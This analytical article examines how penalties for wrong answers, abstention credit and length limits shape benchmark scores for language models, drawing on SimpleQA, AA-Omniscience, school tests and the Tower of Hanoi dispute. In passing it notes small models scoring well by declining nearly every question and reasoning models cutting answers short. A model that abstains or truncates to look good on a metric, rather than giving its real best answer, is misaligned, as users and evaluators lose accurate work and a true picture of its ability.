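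Kalai and colleagues ran every model with and without the check, first with the plain question and then with the scoring rule stated. They stated the rule as the equivalent reward for abstaining, which at L = 3 is 75% of the credit for a right answer. Each cell in the table shows the mean score per question without the check, followed by the mean score with it.

| Model | Accuracy (L = 0), rule not stated | Accuracy (L = 0), rule stated | Net score (L = 1), rule not stated | Net score (L = 1), rule stated |
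|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 13 points, because it discarded some right answers as well as wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, that share fell from about 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by 7 points. Most people would prefer that result for most purposes, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would conclude that the check made the model worse.

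When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt the check. The evidence for this is weaker at L = 0 than at L = 1. A check that makes a model abstain is useless when the model has been told never to abstain, so at L = 0 they used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The first two columns of scores therefore differ in both the check and the prompt, and picking the better of two answers might well raise accuracy even if the prompt didn't mention scoring.

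At L = 1, the check is the same in both columns and helps in both, so deducting a point for each error was enough to make it look worthwhile, whether or not the models were told about the deduction. Telling the models the rule had a separate effect, visible in the scores without the check. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told that each error would lose a point. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess, which closed most of its gap to Grok 4.

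Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, even though the prompt stated the rule. At L = 3, a model must get 75% of the questions it answers right to break even, and Gemini 3 Pro got only about 72% right when the prompt mentioned no penalty. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

### Whether models follow the stated rule

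Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. A model could also get a negative score by ignoring the scoring rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't guarantee that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. To do well, the model has to estimate that chance and compare it with the threshold in the prompt.

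Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined these steps separately in small open models. The main tests used Kalai and colleagues' wording on twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

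This apparent caution had almost nothing to do with the threshold. With the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. Even when Moon supplied the missing estimate, by showing the models one of their own answers and stating the probability that it was correct, the threshold had hardly any effect on whether they chose to give the answer.

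These models are far smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the threshold. But the result suggests that a model scored with an open rubric may abstain a lot because the prompt reminded it that abstaining was possible. Evaluators can only tell whether it is following the rule by varying the penalty and seeing whether its decisions change, as Moon recommends.

Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was right, converted that judgment into a probability using questions with known answers, and released only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. But the conversion didn't always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and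 applied it to another set, on more obscure subjects, the score at the 75% threshold was lower than that of a model that always abstains.

### Objections to the open rubric

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be for them. The 63.2% of questions that GPT-5-mini left unanswered is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary user will see than the 1.5% it left unanswered when told to guess. The open rubric tests what the model can do when someone spells out the stakes. This matters in practice because a company that builds a medical or legal service on top of a model can put such an instruction in every prompt. For a general-purpose chatbot, it seems more informative to leave the rule unstated and publish the wrong answers alongside the right ones.

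Another weakness of SimpleQA is that its grades barely reflect how confident a reply sounds. For a question asking the names of Barack Obama's children, the grader is told to mark "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct, and a tentative suggestion that one of them is called James as incorrect. Both replies would get the same grades without the hedging. But a hedged error usually does less harm than a confident one, because a reader who sees "I'm not sure" can check the answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring should eventually take such language into account.

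Hedging can also make the grader inconsistent. Haas and colleagues had it grade the same replies ten times and looked for those whose grades varied most. One reply, about how long a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, said that the show gives no exact number but that he had clearly been there for a very long time. This could be read as a false claim about the show or as a way of not answering.

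Grading a reply as an abstention rather than an error makes no difference to ordinary accuracy, because both score zero. With a penalty of 3 for errors, it changes the score for that reply by three points. Penalties therefore make scores depend on a distinction that graders find hard, and their disagreements can be large. For one model in Moon's study, a language-model grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simpler program that looked for an explicit statement of abstention in the first sentence found 1%. Evaluators who deduct points for errors ought to check how reliably their grader recognises abstentions.

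There is also a conflict of interest, which Kalai and colleagues declare. Three of the four people who wrote the *Nature* paper work or have worked for OpenAI, and the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini benefits the company because it shows that a newer OpenAI product is better than its accuracy suggests. This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and Haas and colleagues found the same reversal at Google, a direct competitor. Anyone can check the proof, and the questions and code are public. The experiment also doesn't favor GPT-5, which without the check finished behind Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 on the net score with the rule stated.

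### Scoring the probabilities behind an answer

A penalty depends only on the reply that the model finally gives. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes scoring the probabilities behind the reply instead. The method applies to multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" added as an option. Software reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option and combines them into the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS):

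**DCS = (p_right − p_wrong) × (1 − p_IDK)**

Here p_right is the probability on the right answer, p_wrong the total probability on all the wrong ones, and p_IDK the probability on "I don't know". The score ranges from −1, when a model puts all its probability on a wrong answer, to 1, when it puts it all on the right one. It is 0 when all the probability is on "I don't know". Burns also allows different weights for right and wrong answers, which play the same role as the penalty L.

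Burns illustrates the idea with two models that both put 40% on the right answer.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | 40% |
| All wrong answers together | 59% | 21% |
| "I don't know" | 1% | 39% |
| DCS | −0.19 | 0.12 |

In both cases the right answer is the most likely option, so both models choose it and earn full marks for accuracy and a full point on the net score. DCS scores them differently because the first model puts most of its probability on wrong answers and could easily have chosen one, while the second came close to answering "I don't know".

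Burns applied DCS to six small models on twelve existing benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, all six models scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.68.

This describes a model's confidence more fully than a right-or-wrong grade does, but it is less suitable as a target because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a question has two options and a model's actual confidence in the first is 60%. If it reports 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 when the first option is right and −0.2 when the second is, for an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports 100% for the first option, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, five times as high.

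Burns acknowledges that DCS is not a proper scoring rule, but argues that avoiding confident errors matters more. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. A model that maximised DCS would instead put all its probability on its best answer whenever that answer was more than 50% likely, and all of it on "I don't know" otherwise. It would show none of the hedging that DCS was designed to detect, and the net score already rewards the same behaviour. DCS also requires a fixed list of options, so it can't be applied directly to SimpleQA, where the model writes its own answer.

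### Does the scoring cause hallucinations?

The SimpleQA results show that accuracy can rank a model that guesses above one that makes far fewer errors, and can make a useful check look harmful. Kalai and colleagues claim more broadly that models continue to hallucinate, meaning they present plausible false statements as fact, partly because developers select them by accuracy.

Their paper traces the origin of hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to scoring. In their 2025 blog post, they also grant that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it has little basis for predicting a stranger's birthday that it has seen once or never. In an idealised setting, they prove that the rate of hallucination on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear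 exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The scoring is supposed to matter later, when developers could train a model to abstain but may decide not to because its accuracy would drop. An argument about incentives supports this step, but there is little direct evidence for it. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models or document a case in which a developer rejected a more cautious version of a model because of a leaderboard.

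The closest evidence comes from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which compares models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. The model trained without a penalty almost never abstained. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 154. These were mostly good choices, since the model without a penalty solved only 33.6% of those problems, compared with 88.5% of the whole set. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 878 problems. The model without a penalty solved 75.2% of those, so the heavier penalty also suppressed many answers that would probably have been right.

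A scoring rule shapes a model's behaviour directly when it is part of training. A public benchmark influences behaviour less directly, through the choices of developers who also care about other things. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it left more than half of SimpleQA's questions unanswered and had lower accuracy than the model before it.

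## Points deducted for wrong answers: school examinations and AA-Omniscience

Many school examiners deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing long before language models existed. The company Artificial Analysis does the same to language models in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. School examiners usually deduct just enough to cancel the average gain from blind guessing, while Artificial Analysis deducts a full point to discourage false statements.

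### The correction for guessing

On a multiple-choice test with k options per question, a candidate who picks at random gets one question in k right. The traditional correction for guessing removes this luck from the total:

**corrected score = right answers − wrong answers/(k − 1)**

A blind guess wins 1 point with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k − 1) points with probability (k − 1)/k, so its expected value is

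1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0

Suppose a candidate knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test with five options per question, and guesses blindly on the other 40. On average, 8 of those guesses are right and 32 are wrong. The corrected score is 68 − 32/4 = 60, which is the number of answers the candidate knew.

This holds only on average. Each blind guess gains a point or loses a quarter of one, and over 40 guesses the standard deviation of the total is about 3.2 points, so a cautious candidate might reasonably leave all 40 blank.

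Candidates can often rule out some options, however, and leaving those questions blank lowers their expected score. With a deduction of 1/(k − 1), a guess breaks even when its chance of being right is 1/k, so ruling out a single option is enough to make guessing worthwhile. On a five-option test, a guess after ruling out one option gains an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points. Narrowing the choice to two raises the average gain to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.38 points. If two candidates can each narrow ten questions down to two options, but only one of them guesses, that candidate will score nearly four points more on average without knowing any more.

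### Why the SAT and Chile ended their deductions

The SAT, an admissions test for American universities, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. The College Board, which runs the test, ended the deduction when it redesigned the test in 2016, and cut the number of options to four. It said that counting only right answers was simpler and would encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

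When wrong answers carry no deduction, a candidate's best strategy is to answer every question. On a four-option test, someone who knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses blindly on the rest can expect to score 70. Guessing inflates scores, but if everyone answers every question, candidates who know more still score higher on average.

Chile made the same change in its national university entrance test, which also had five options and a quarter-point deduction. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) compares candidates' answers before and after. While the deduction was in force, women skipped considerably more questions than men. Removing it reduced that gap and also narrowed the gap in scores, the latter mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

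A comparison of different years can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Experiments give cleaner evidence on the mechanism. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from SAT subject tests and varied whether errors cost points. Without a deduction, everyone answered every question. With a small one, and with the task presented as an SAT, women left more questions blank than men, though they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored worse. (Baldiga and Coffman are the same researcher, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

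Giving credit for blanks has a similar effect to deducting points for wrong answers, as their equivalence suggests. In *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (2021), Iriberri and Rey-Biel examined about 10,000 mathematics tests on which half the questions gave some credit for a blank and the other half gave none. Girls left more questions blank than boys did when blanks earned credit, which lowered the girls' final scores and rankings.

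A deduction therefore makes a test measure willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. This is a serious flaw in a university entrance test, which is supposed to measure what candidates know, but much less of a flaw in a test of language models, because a buyer wants to know how readily a model makes things up.

The usual reason for the deduction, which is to cancel out the points gained by lucky guesses, also doesn't apply to open-ended questions. As the number of options k grows, blind guesses succeed less often, and the deduction of 1/(k − 1) shrinks towards zero. Deducting points on an open-ended test therefore needs a different justification, which is that false answers do harm.

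### Questions and grades in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative publications, then revises or discards the unclear ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases fit that description, so the agent changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent also tries the questions on models from several laboratories to keep the test difficult.

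Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model then assigns one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place.

| Grade | Example | Points |
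|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | 1 |
| Partially correct | "25" | 0 |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | −1 |
| Not attempted | The model says it isn't certain of the value | 0 |

The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, is the average number of points per question multiplied by 100. It runs from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is right. Artificial Analysis also publishes overall accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not right.

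Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions from the previous version that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores directly with the old ones.

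### How the three measures fit together

Any two of the three published figures determine the third. With C, W and N as before, write *a* for overall accuracy and *h* for the hallucination rate, both as fractions:

a = C/N and h = W/(N − C)

The second equation gives W = h(N − C). Dividing by N turns this into W/N = h(1 − a), the share of all questions that the model got wrong. Subtracting it from the accuracy gives

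**net score = a − h(1 − a)**

multiplied by 100 to put it on the published scale.

The formula reproduces the published scores of very different models. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives all three figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The figures for MiniCPM5-2B, a small model from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

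| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score from the formula | Published net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 9.9 | 10 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 22% | −12.2 | −12 |

The small differences come from rounding in the published percentages.

### What a hallucination rate of 88% means

Gemini 3 Pro's 88% is the share of wrong answers among the replies that were not right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 54 right and 40 wrong, and on the other 6 it abstained or gave a partial answer, so the 88% comes from dividing 40 by 46. Wrong answers made up only 40% of all its replies, and 43% of those that were either right or wrong.

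The Batch's article made the mistake of defining the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" while reporting 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Under that definition, the right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. Another article in the newsletter, *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, correctly describes the rate as the proportion of wrong answers among all non-correct attempts, including refusals.

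Others have also struggled to describe the measure. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* calls it the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would always be 100%. VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explains a related model's 91% rate better. It says that the model makes up an answer in 91% of the cases where it doesn't know one, and that this doesn't mean 91% of its answers are wrong.

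Even that explanation is slightly too strong. The grader checks only whether an answer is correct, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge and is left out of the calculation. An error that the model learned from a faulty source counts as a hallucination, though the model may have had no evidence that it was wrong.

### The leaders from launch to December 2026

At launch, only three of the 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows the leaders on each measure at launch and on three later dates. The launch figures are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and Jackson and colleagues. The later figures are from the company's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in April, its successor to that leaderboard in September, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

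| | November 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | Grok 4, 39% | GPT-5.5, 57% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |
| Highest net score | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Grok 4.20, 17% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |

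The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in just over a year, even though version 1.1 dropped the easiest questions. (Claude Fable 5.2's entry includes answers from a second model, used when a safety filter blocks the first.) On three of the four dates, a different model led on each measure.

Despite this progress, the hallucination rate is higher for the newer model. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model at launch by net score, got 36% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 48%, so it got about 31% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it got only 12% wrong, on a harder set of questions. But the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not right. Claude Fable 5.2 had only 21 such replies in every 100, and 12 of them were wrong answers, which gives a rate of 57%.

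Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is also hard to judge without its accuracy. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be above about 64. By the formula, its accuracy is then at most about 66%, which means it gave no answer, or only a partial one, to at least roughly a third of the questions.

### What each measure hides

As on SimpleQA, accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. On a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55%. The net score still rose from 16 to 33, because the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%.

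The net score doesn't show how much a model knows. At launch, Grok 4 got about 39% of questions right and about 39% wrong, for a net score barely above zero. In May 2026, OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-1B declined the vast majority of questions and scored −1 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model*, 2026). The two scores are almost equal, even though Grok 4 got far more questions right.

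Jackson and colleagues foresaw this problem and calculated that a model that abstained on every question would have placed fourth out of 36 at launch. They considered the case rare, since every model they tested had attempted at least 42% of the questions. Six months later, MiniCPM5-1B came close to abstaining on every question. It still did better than other models of its size, which scored between −70 and −89, meaning they gave at least 70 wrong answers per 100 questions. A small model that abstains when it can't answer is more useful than one that invents answers, for instance because a developer could have it look up the facts instead.

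The hallucination rate is the easiest of the three to misread, because a model can have a low rate and still get almost no questions right. In mid-2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%; the next lowest was 12%. Solving the formula for accuracy gives a = (net score + h)/(1 + h), which shows that MiniCPM5-1B got less than 1% of the questions right, even with the most favourable rounding.

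A user who took the ranking at face value asked on the model's download page why it was beating the leading models with almost no hallucinations, and called it a nearly ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB replied that the result was not necessarily a mistake, but that a small model can score well on this measure by often refusing to answer. The developers had left the result out of their own benchmark list for that reason.

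The problem comes from the formula, under which replacing an abstention with an answer can never lower the hallucination rate. If the answer is wrong, the rate rises from W/(N − C) to (W + 1)/(N − C). If the answer is right, the rate becomes W/(N − C − 1). The number of errors is the same but the denominator is smaller by one, so the rate still rises unless the model has made no errors.

Claude Fable 5.2, for example, got 79% of questions right and 12% wrong, so its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it answered one more question in a hundred and got it right, its rate would increase to 12/20, or 60%. Yet its users would be better off, and its accuracy and net score would each rise by a point.

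A higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the rise to the model answering more often when uncertain. That may well be right, but higher accuracy alone could have caused part of the increase, and separating the two effects requires knowing the share of wrong answers.

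### When a right answer lowers the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also includes the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations that is widely used to compare models. The methodology for version 5.0.1 gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (1 − h). Raschka (2026) lists the same weights for version 5.0. The index doesn't include the net score.

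On the index's 100-point scale, AA-Omniscience therefore contributes

**10a + 5(1 − h)**

Starting from Claude Fable 5.2's implied figures, the table shows what happens if the outcome changes on one question in every hundred.

| Change | Right / wrong / neither | Hallucination rate | Contribution to the index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 / 12 / 9 | 57.1% | 10.04 | |
| An abstention becomes a right answer | 80 / 12 / 8 | 60.0% | 10.00 | −0.04 |
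| A wrong answer becomes a right one | 80 / 11 / 9 | 55.0% | 10.25 | +0.21 |
| A wrong answer becomes an abstention | 79 / 11 / 10 | 52.4% | 10.28 | +0.24 |

The extra right answer lowers the combined score because it adds 0.10 points through accuracy but subtracts 0.14 through the hallucination rate. Correcting an error also raises the score slightly less than replacing it with "I don't know". The loss from the extra right answer appears for all values that round to the published 79 and 67.

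When does this happen? Let *w* be the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, so that h = w/(1 − a). If *w* stays fixed while accuracy rises, the contribution changes at a rate of

10 − 5w/(1 − a)²

Substituting w = h(1 − a) shows that this is negative when

**h > 2(1 − a)**

Since *h* can't exceed 1, only a model that gets more than half the questions right can meet the condition. With a hallucination rate of 57%, the problem starts at an accuracy of about 71%. It could not have affected any model at launch, when the best accuracy was 39%, but it has appeared as models have improved.

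A loss of 0.04 points is too small to matter in practice, but the loss grows with larger improvements. If a model went from 79% right to 85% by answering questions on which it had abstained, and still got 12% wrong, its hallucination rate would rise to 80% and its contribution would fall by about half a point. That could be enough to rank the better of two closely matched models below the other.

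A simple repair is to replace *h* with *w*, the share of all questions answered wrongly, making the contribution 10a + 5(1 − w). This ranks models in the same way as a penalty of half a point per error, so an extra right answer would always raise the score, and a guess would raise the expected score if its chance of being right was above one third. But *w* depends on knowledge as well as restraint, because a model that knows more has fewer opportunities to be wrong. Artificial Analysis presumably chose *h* to isolate restraint, but *h* doesn't isolate it either, because its denominator depends on knowledge.

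### Can one penalty suit both trivia and medicine?

Jackson and colleagues took the idea of a fixed penalty from Wei and colleagues' work on SimpleQA and set the penalty at 1 for all six subject areas. This makes the score easy to understand, because a positive score means that a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. But it also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, whether the question is about a drug or a programming language.

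The resulting break-even point of 50% is lower than most people would accept from a doctor, but too high for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses no points.

Setting a separate penalty for each subject would help only a little, because the harm depends on the use as much as on the topic. One of the benchmark's anatomy questions asks how many arteries enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. A student who gets this wrong while revising can look it up, but a surgeon who gets it wrong might injure a patient. The same category could also include questions on drug doses. Abstaining does little harm if the user can ask someone else, but a great deal in an emergency when there is nobody else to ask, and zero points is then too high a score for it.

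Scores over a range of penalties, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends, would let readers choose their own. They can already work these out from the published figures, because the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score. For a penalty of L points per error, on the same scale of 100, the score is

**accuracy − L × (accuracy − net score)**

For Claude Fable 5.2, this score is 79 − 12L, which is 43 at L = 3, zero at about L = 6.6, and −29 at L = 9. If an error does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, a program that always says "I don't know" would be a better choice for questions like these.

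Gemini 4 Carbon would do much better under a heavy penalty. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it got at most about 4% of all questions wrong. At L = 9, it would score higher than Claude Fable 5.2 if it got at least 15% of the questions right. However, either model might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated that penalty.

Subject-level results would need the same treatment. At launch, Grok 4 had the highest net score in health. Across all subjects, however, it gave a wrong answer in 64% of the cases where it didn't give a right one, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. With a penalty of 3, Claude 4.1 Opus is well ahead across all subjects, at −56 to Grok 4's −78. A hospital choosing between the two would have needed to know the shares of right and wrong answers for the health questions alone, and to judge how much a wrong answer would harm its patients.

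## Answers that run past the length limit: puzzles and long reasoning

Penalties for wrong answers are designed for answers that the model has finished. But reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often reach the length limit first. In 2025, a dispute over puzzles showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model failed to find a solution or only failed to write it all out.

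### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, n disks are stacked by size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

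To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other n − 1 disks to the middle peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the other n − 1 have to move again to get back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives

**M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1**

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and fifteen take 32,767.

The models had to list the moves, and a simulator checked that each move was legal and that the stack ended up on the third peg. A solution with unnecessary moves could pass, but a list that stopped halfway failed, even if every move in it was right. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 replies per model at each puzzle size, after filtering out replies that were not in the requested format.

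Every model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below the length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems. Sceptics welcomed the result, and *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented it as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

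### Lawsen's objections, and the errors in them

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the scoring had caused the collapse. (Claude Opus did most of the writing, according to the acknowledgements.) Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 12-disk solution fits within the limit at about 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution exceeds it at about 82,000. With more than 12 disks, no model could pass by listing the moves, even if it could solve the puzzle.

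Models also stopped before reaching the length limit. A replication posted on Twitter found replies containing the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The simulator would mark such a reply as a failure, just as it would a reply with an illegal move.

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerns another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so every model was bound to score zero on those sizes. An evaluator should either remove such questions or accept "this is impossible" as the right answer. Lawsen also says that the models scored zero for correctly recognising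 that the puzzles were unsolvable, but quotes no reply in which a model did so.

The reply also contained errors. Its first version assumed that models had to write out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning, so the length would grow with the square of the number of moves. A 64,000-token limit would then allow only six or seven disks, close to where the models had failed. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once, and the corrected version puts the maximum at 12 or 13. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks. Nine disks take 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the limit.

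So the limit can't explain where the collapse began. Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models chose to stop early, but the only evidence given is the quoted sentence, without a count of how often models wrote anything like it. Occasional mistakes may account for much of the drop. A model that got each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, and nine disks less than 1%. An all-or-nothing check on a long list of moves can produce a sudden collapse even if the model is equally accurate on every move.

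Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though from too few trials to give a reliable figure. This suggests that the models had learned the method, although they may have only memorized the program, which is a standard exercise for beginners. Shojaee and colleagues, however, were testing whether models could carry out the method, and they report that the models did no better when the prompt supplied an explicit algorithm.

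The models in this dispute are long out of date, so the number of disks at which they failed matters little. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, later ran a similar experiment on tasks such as finding a route through a network, at sizes up to 128. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved most of the tasks at every size. One exception was adding binary numbers, where many replies hit a length limit.

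### Accuracy at a given limit

Long reasoning causes the same difficulty on ordinary benchmarks. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split accuracy into two parts. Let F be the share of replies that finish within the limit b. Then

**accuracy at limit b = F × (accuracy of finished replies) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of cut-off replies)**

They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba that can either reason first or answer directly, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K. When the model reasoned with a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of its replies finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the replies that the limit cut off, 31.8% were right:

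0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

A cut-off reply can be scored as correct because the scoring program took the last number in the text when it found no marked final answer. Some of these replies may have been cut off while the model was checking an answer it had already reached, and others may have ended on the right number by chance.

| Treatment of cut-off replies | With reasoning | Direct answers |
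|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.0% | about 93% |
| Scored on any answer the program finds | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Counted as wrong | 37.0% | about 93% |

The choice of rule for scoring cut-off replies hardly affects the direct answers' scores, because 99.7% of those answers finished. Reasoning looks better than answering directly if the evaluator leaves out cut-off replies, but much worse under either of the other rules.

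When the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens, the model's accuracy with reasoning was about 93%, about the same as when it answered directly. If the replies that had finished within 512 tokens stayed the same, about 90% of the others must have been right at the higher limit. Compared with the 93% figure, leaving out the cut-off replies had overstated the model's accuracy by about 6 points, and counting them as wrong had understated it by about 56.

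### Long replies and hard questions

Leaving out cut-off replies raises a model's score because they aren't a random sample. Models write more on questions they find hard, so the limit mostly removes hard questions. The effect is most extreme at 256 tokens, where only 1.4% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning replies finished. All of them (about 18) were right, so leaving out the rest would give a score of 100%. Like Gemma-4's perfect score on two readable replies, this is very little evidence of how the model would do on the other questions.

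Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the lengths of right and wrong replies more generally, using eight runs of open models on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. A random right reply was shorter than a random wrong one from the same run 84% to 93% of the time, both with and without reasoning.

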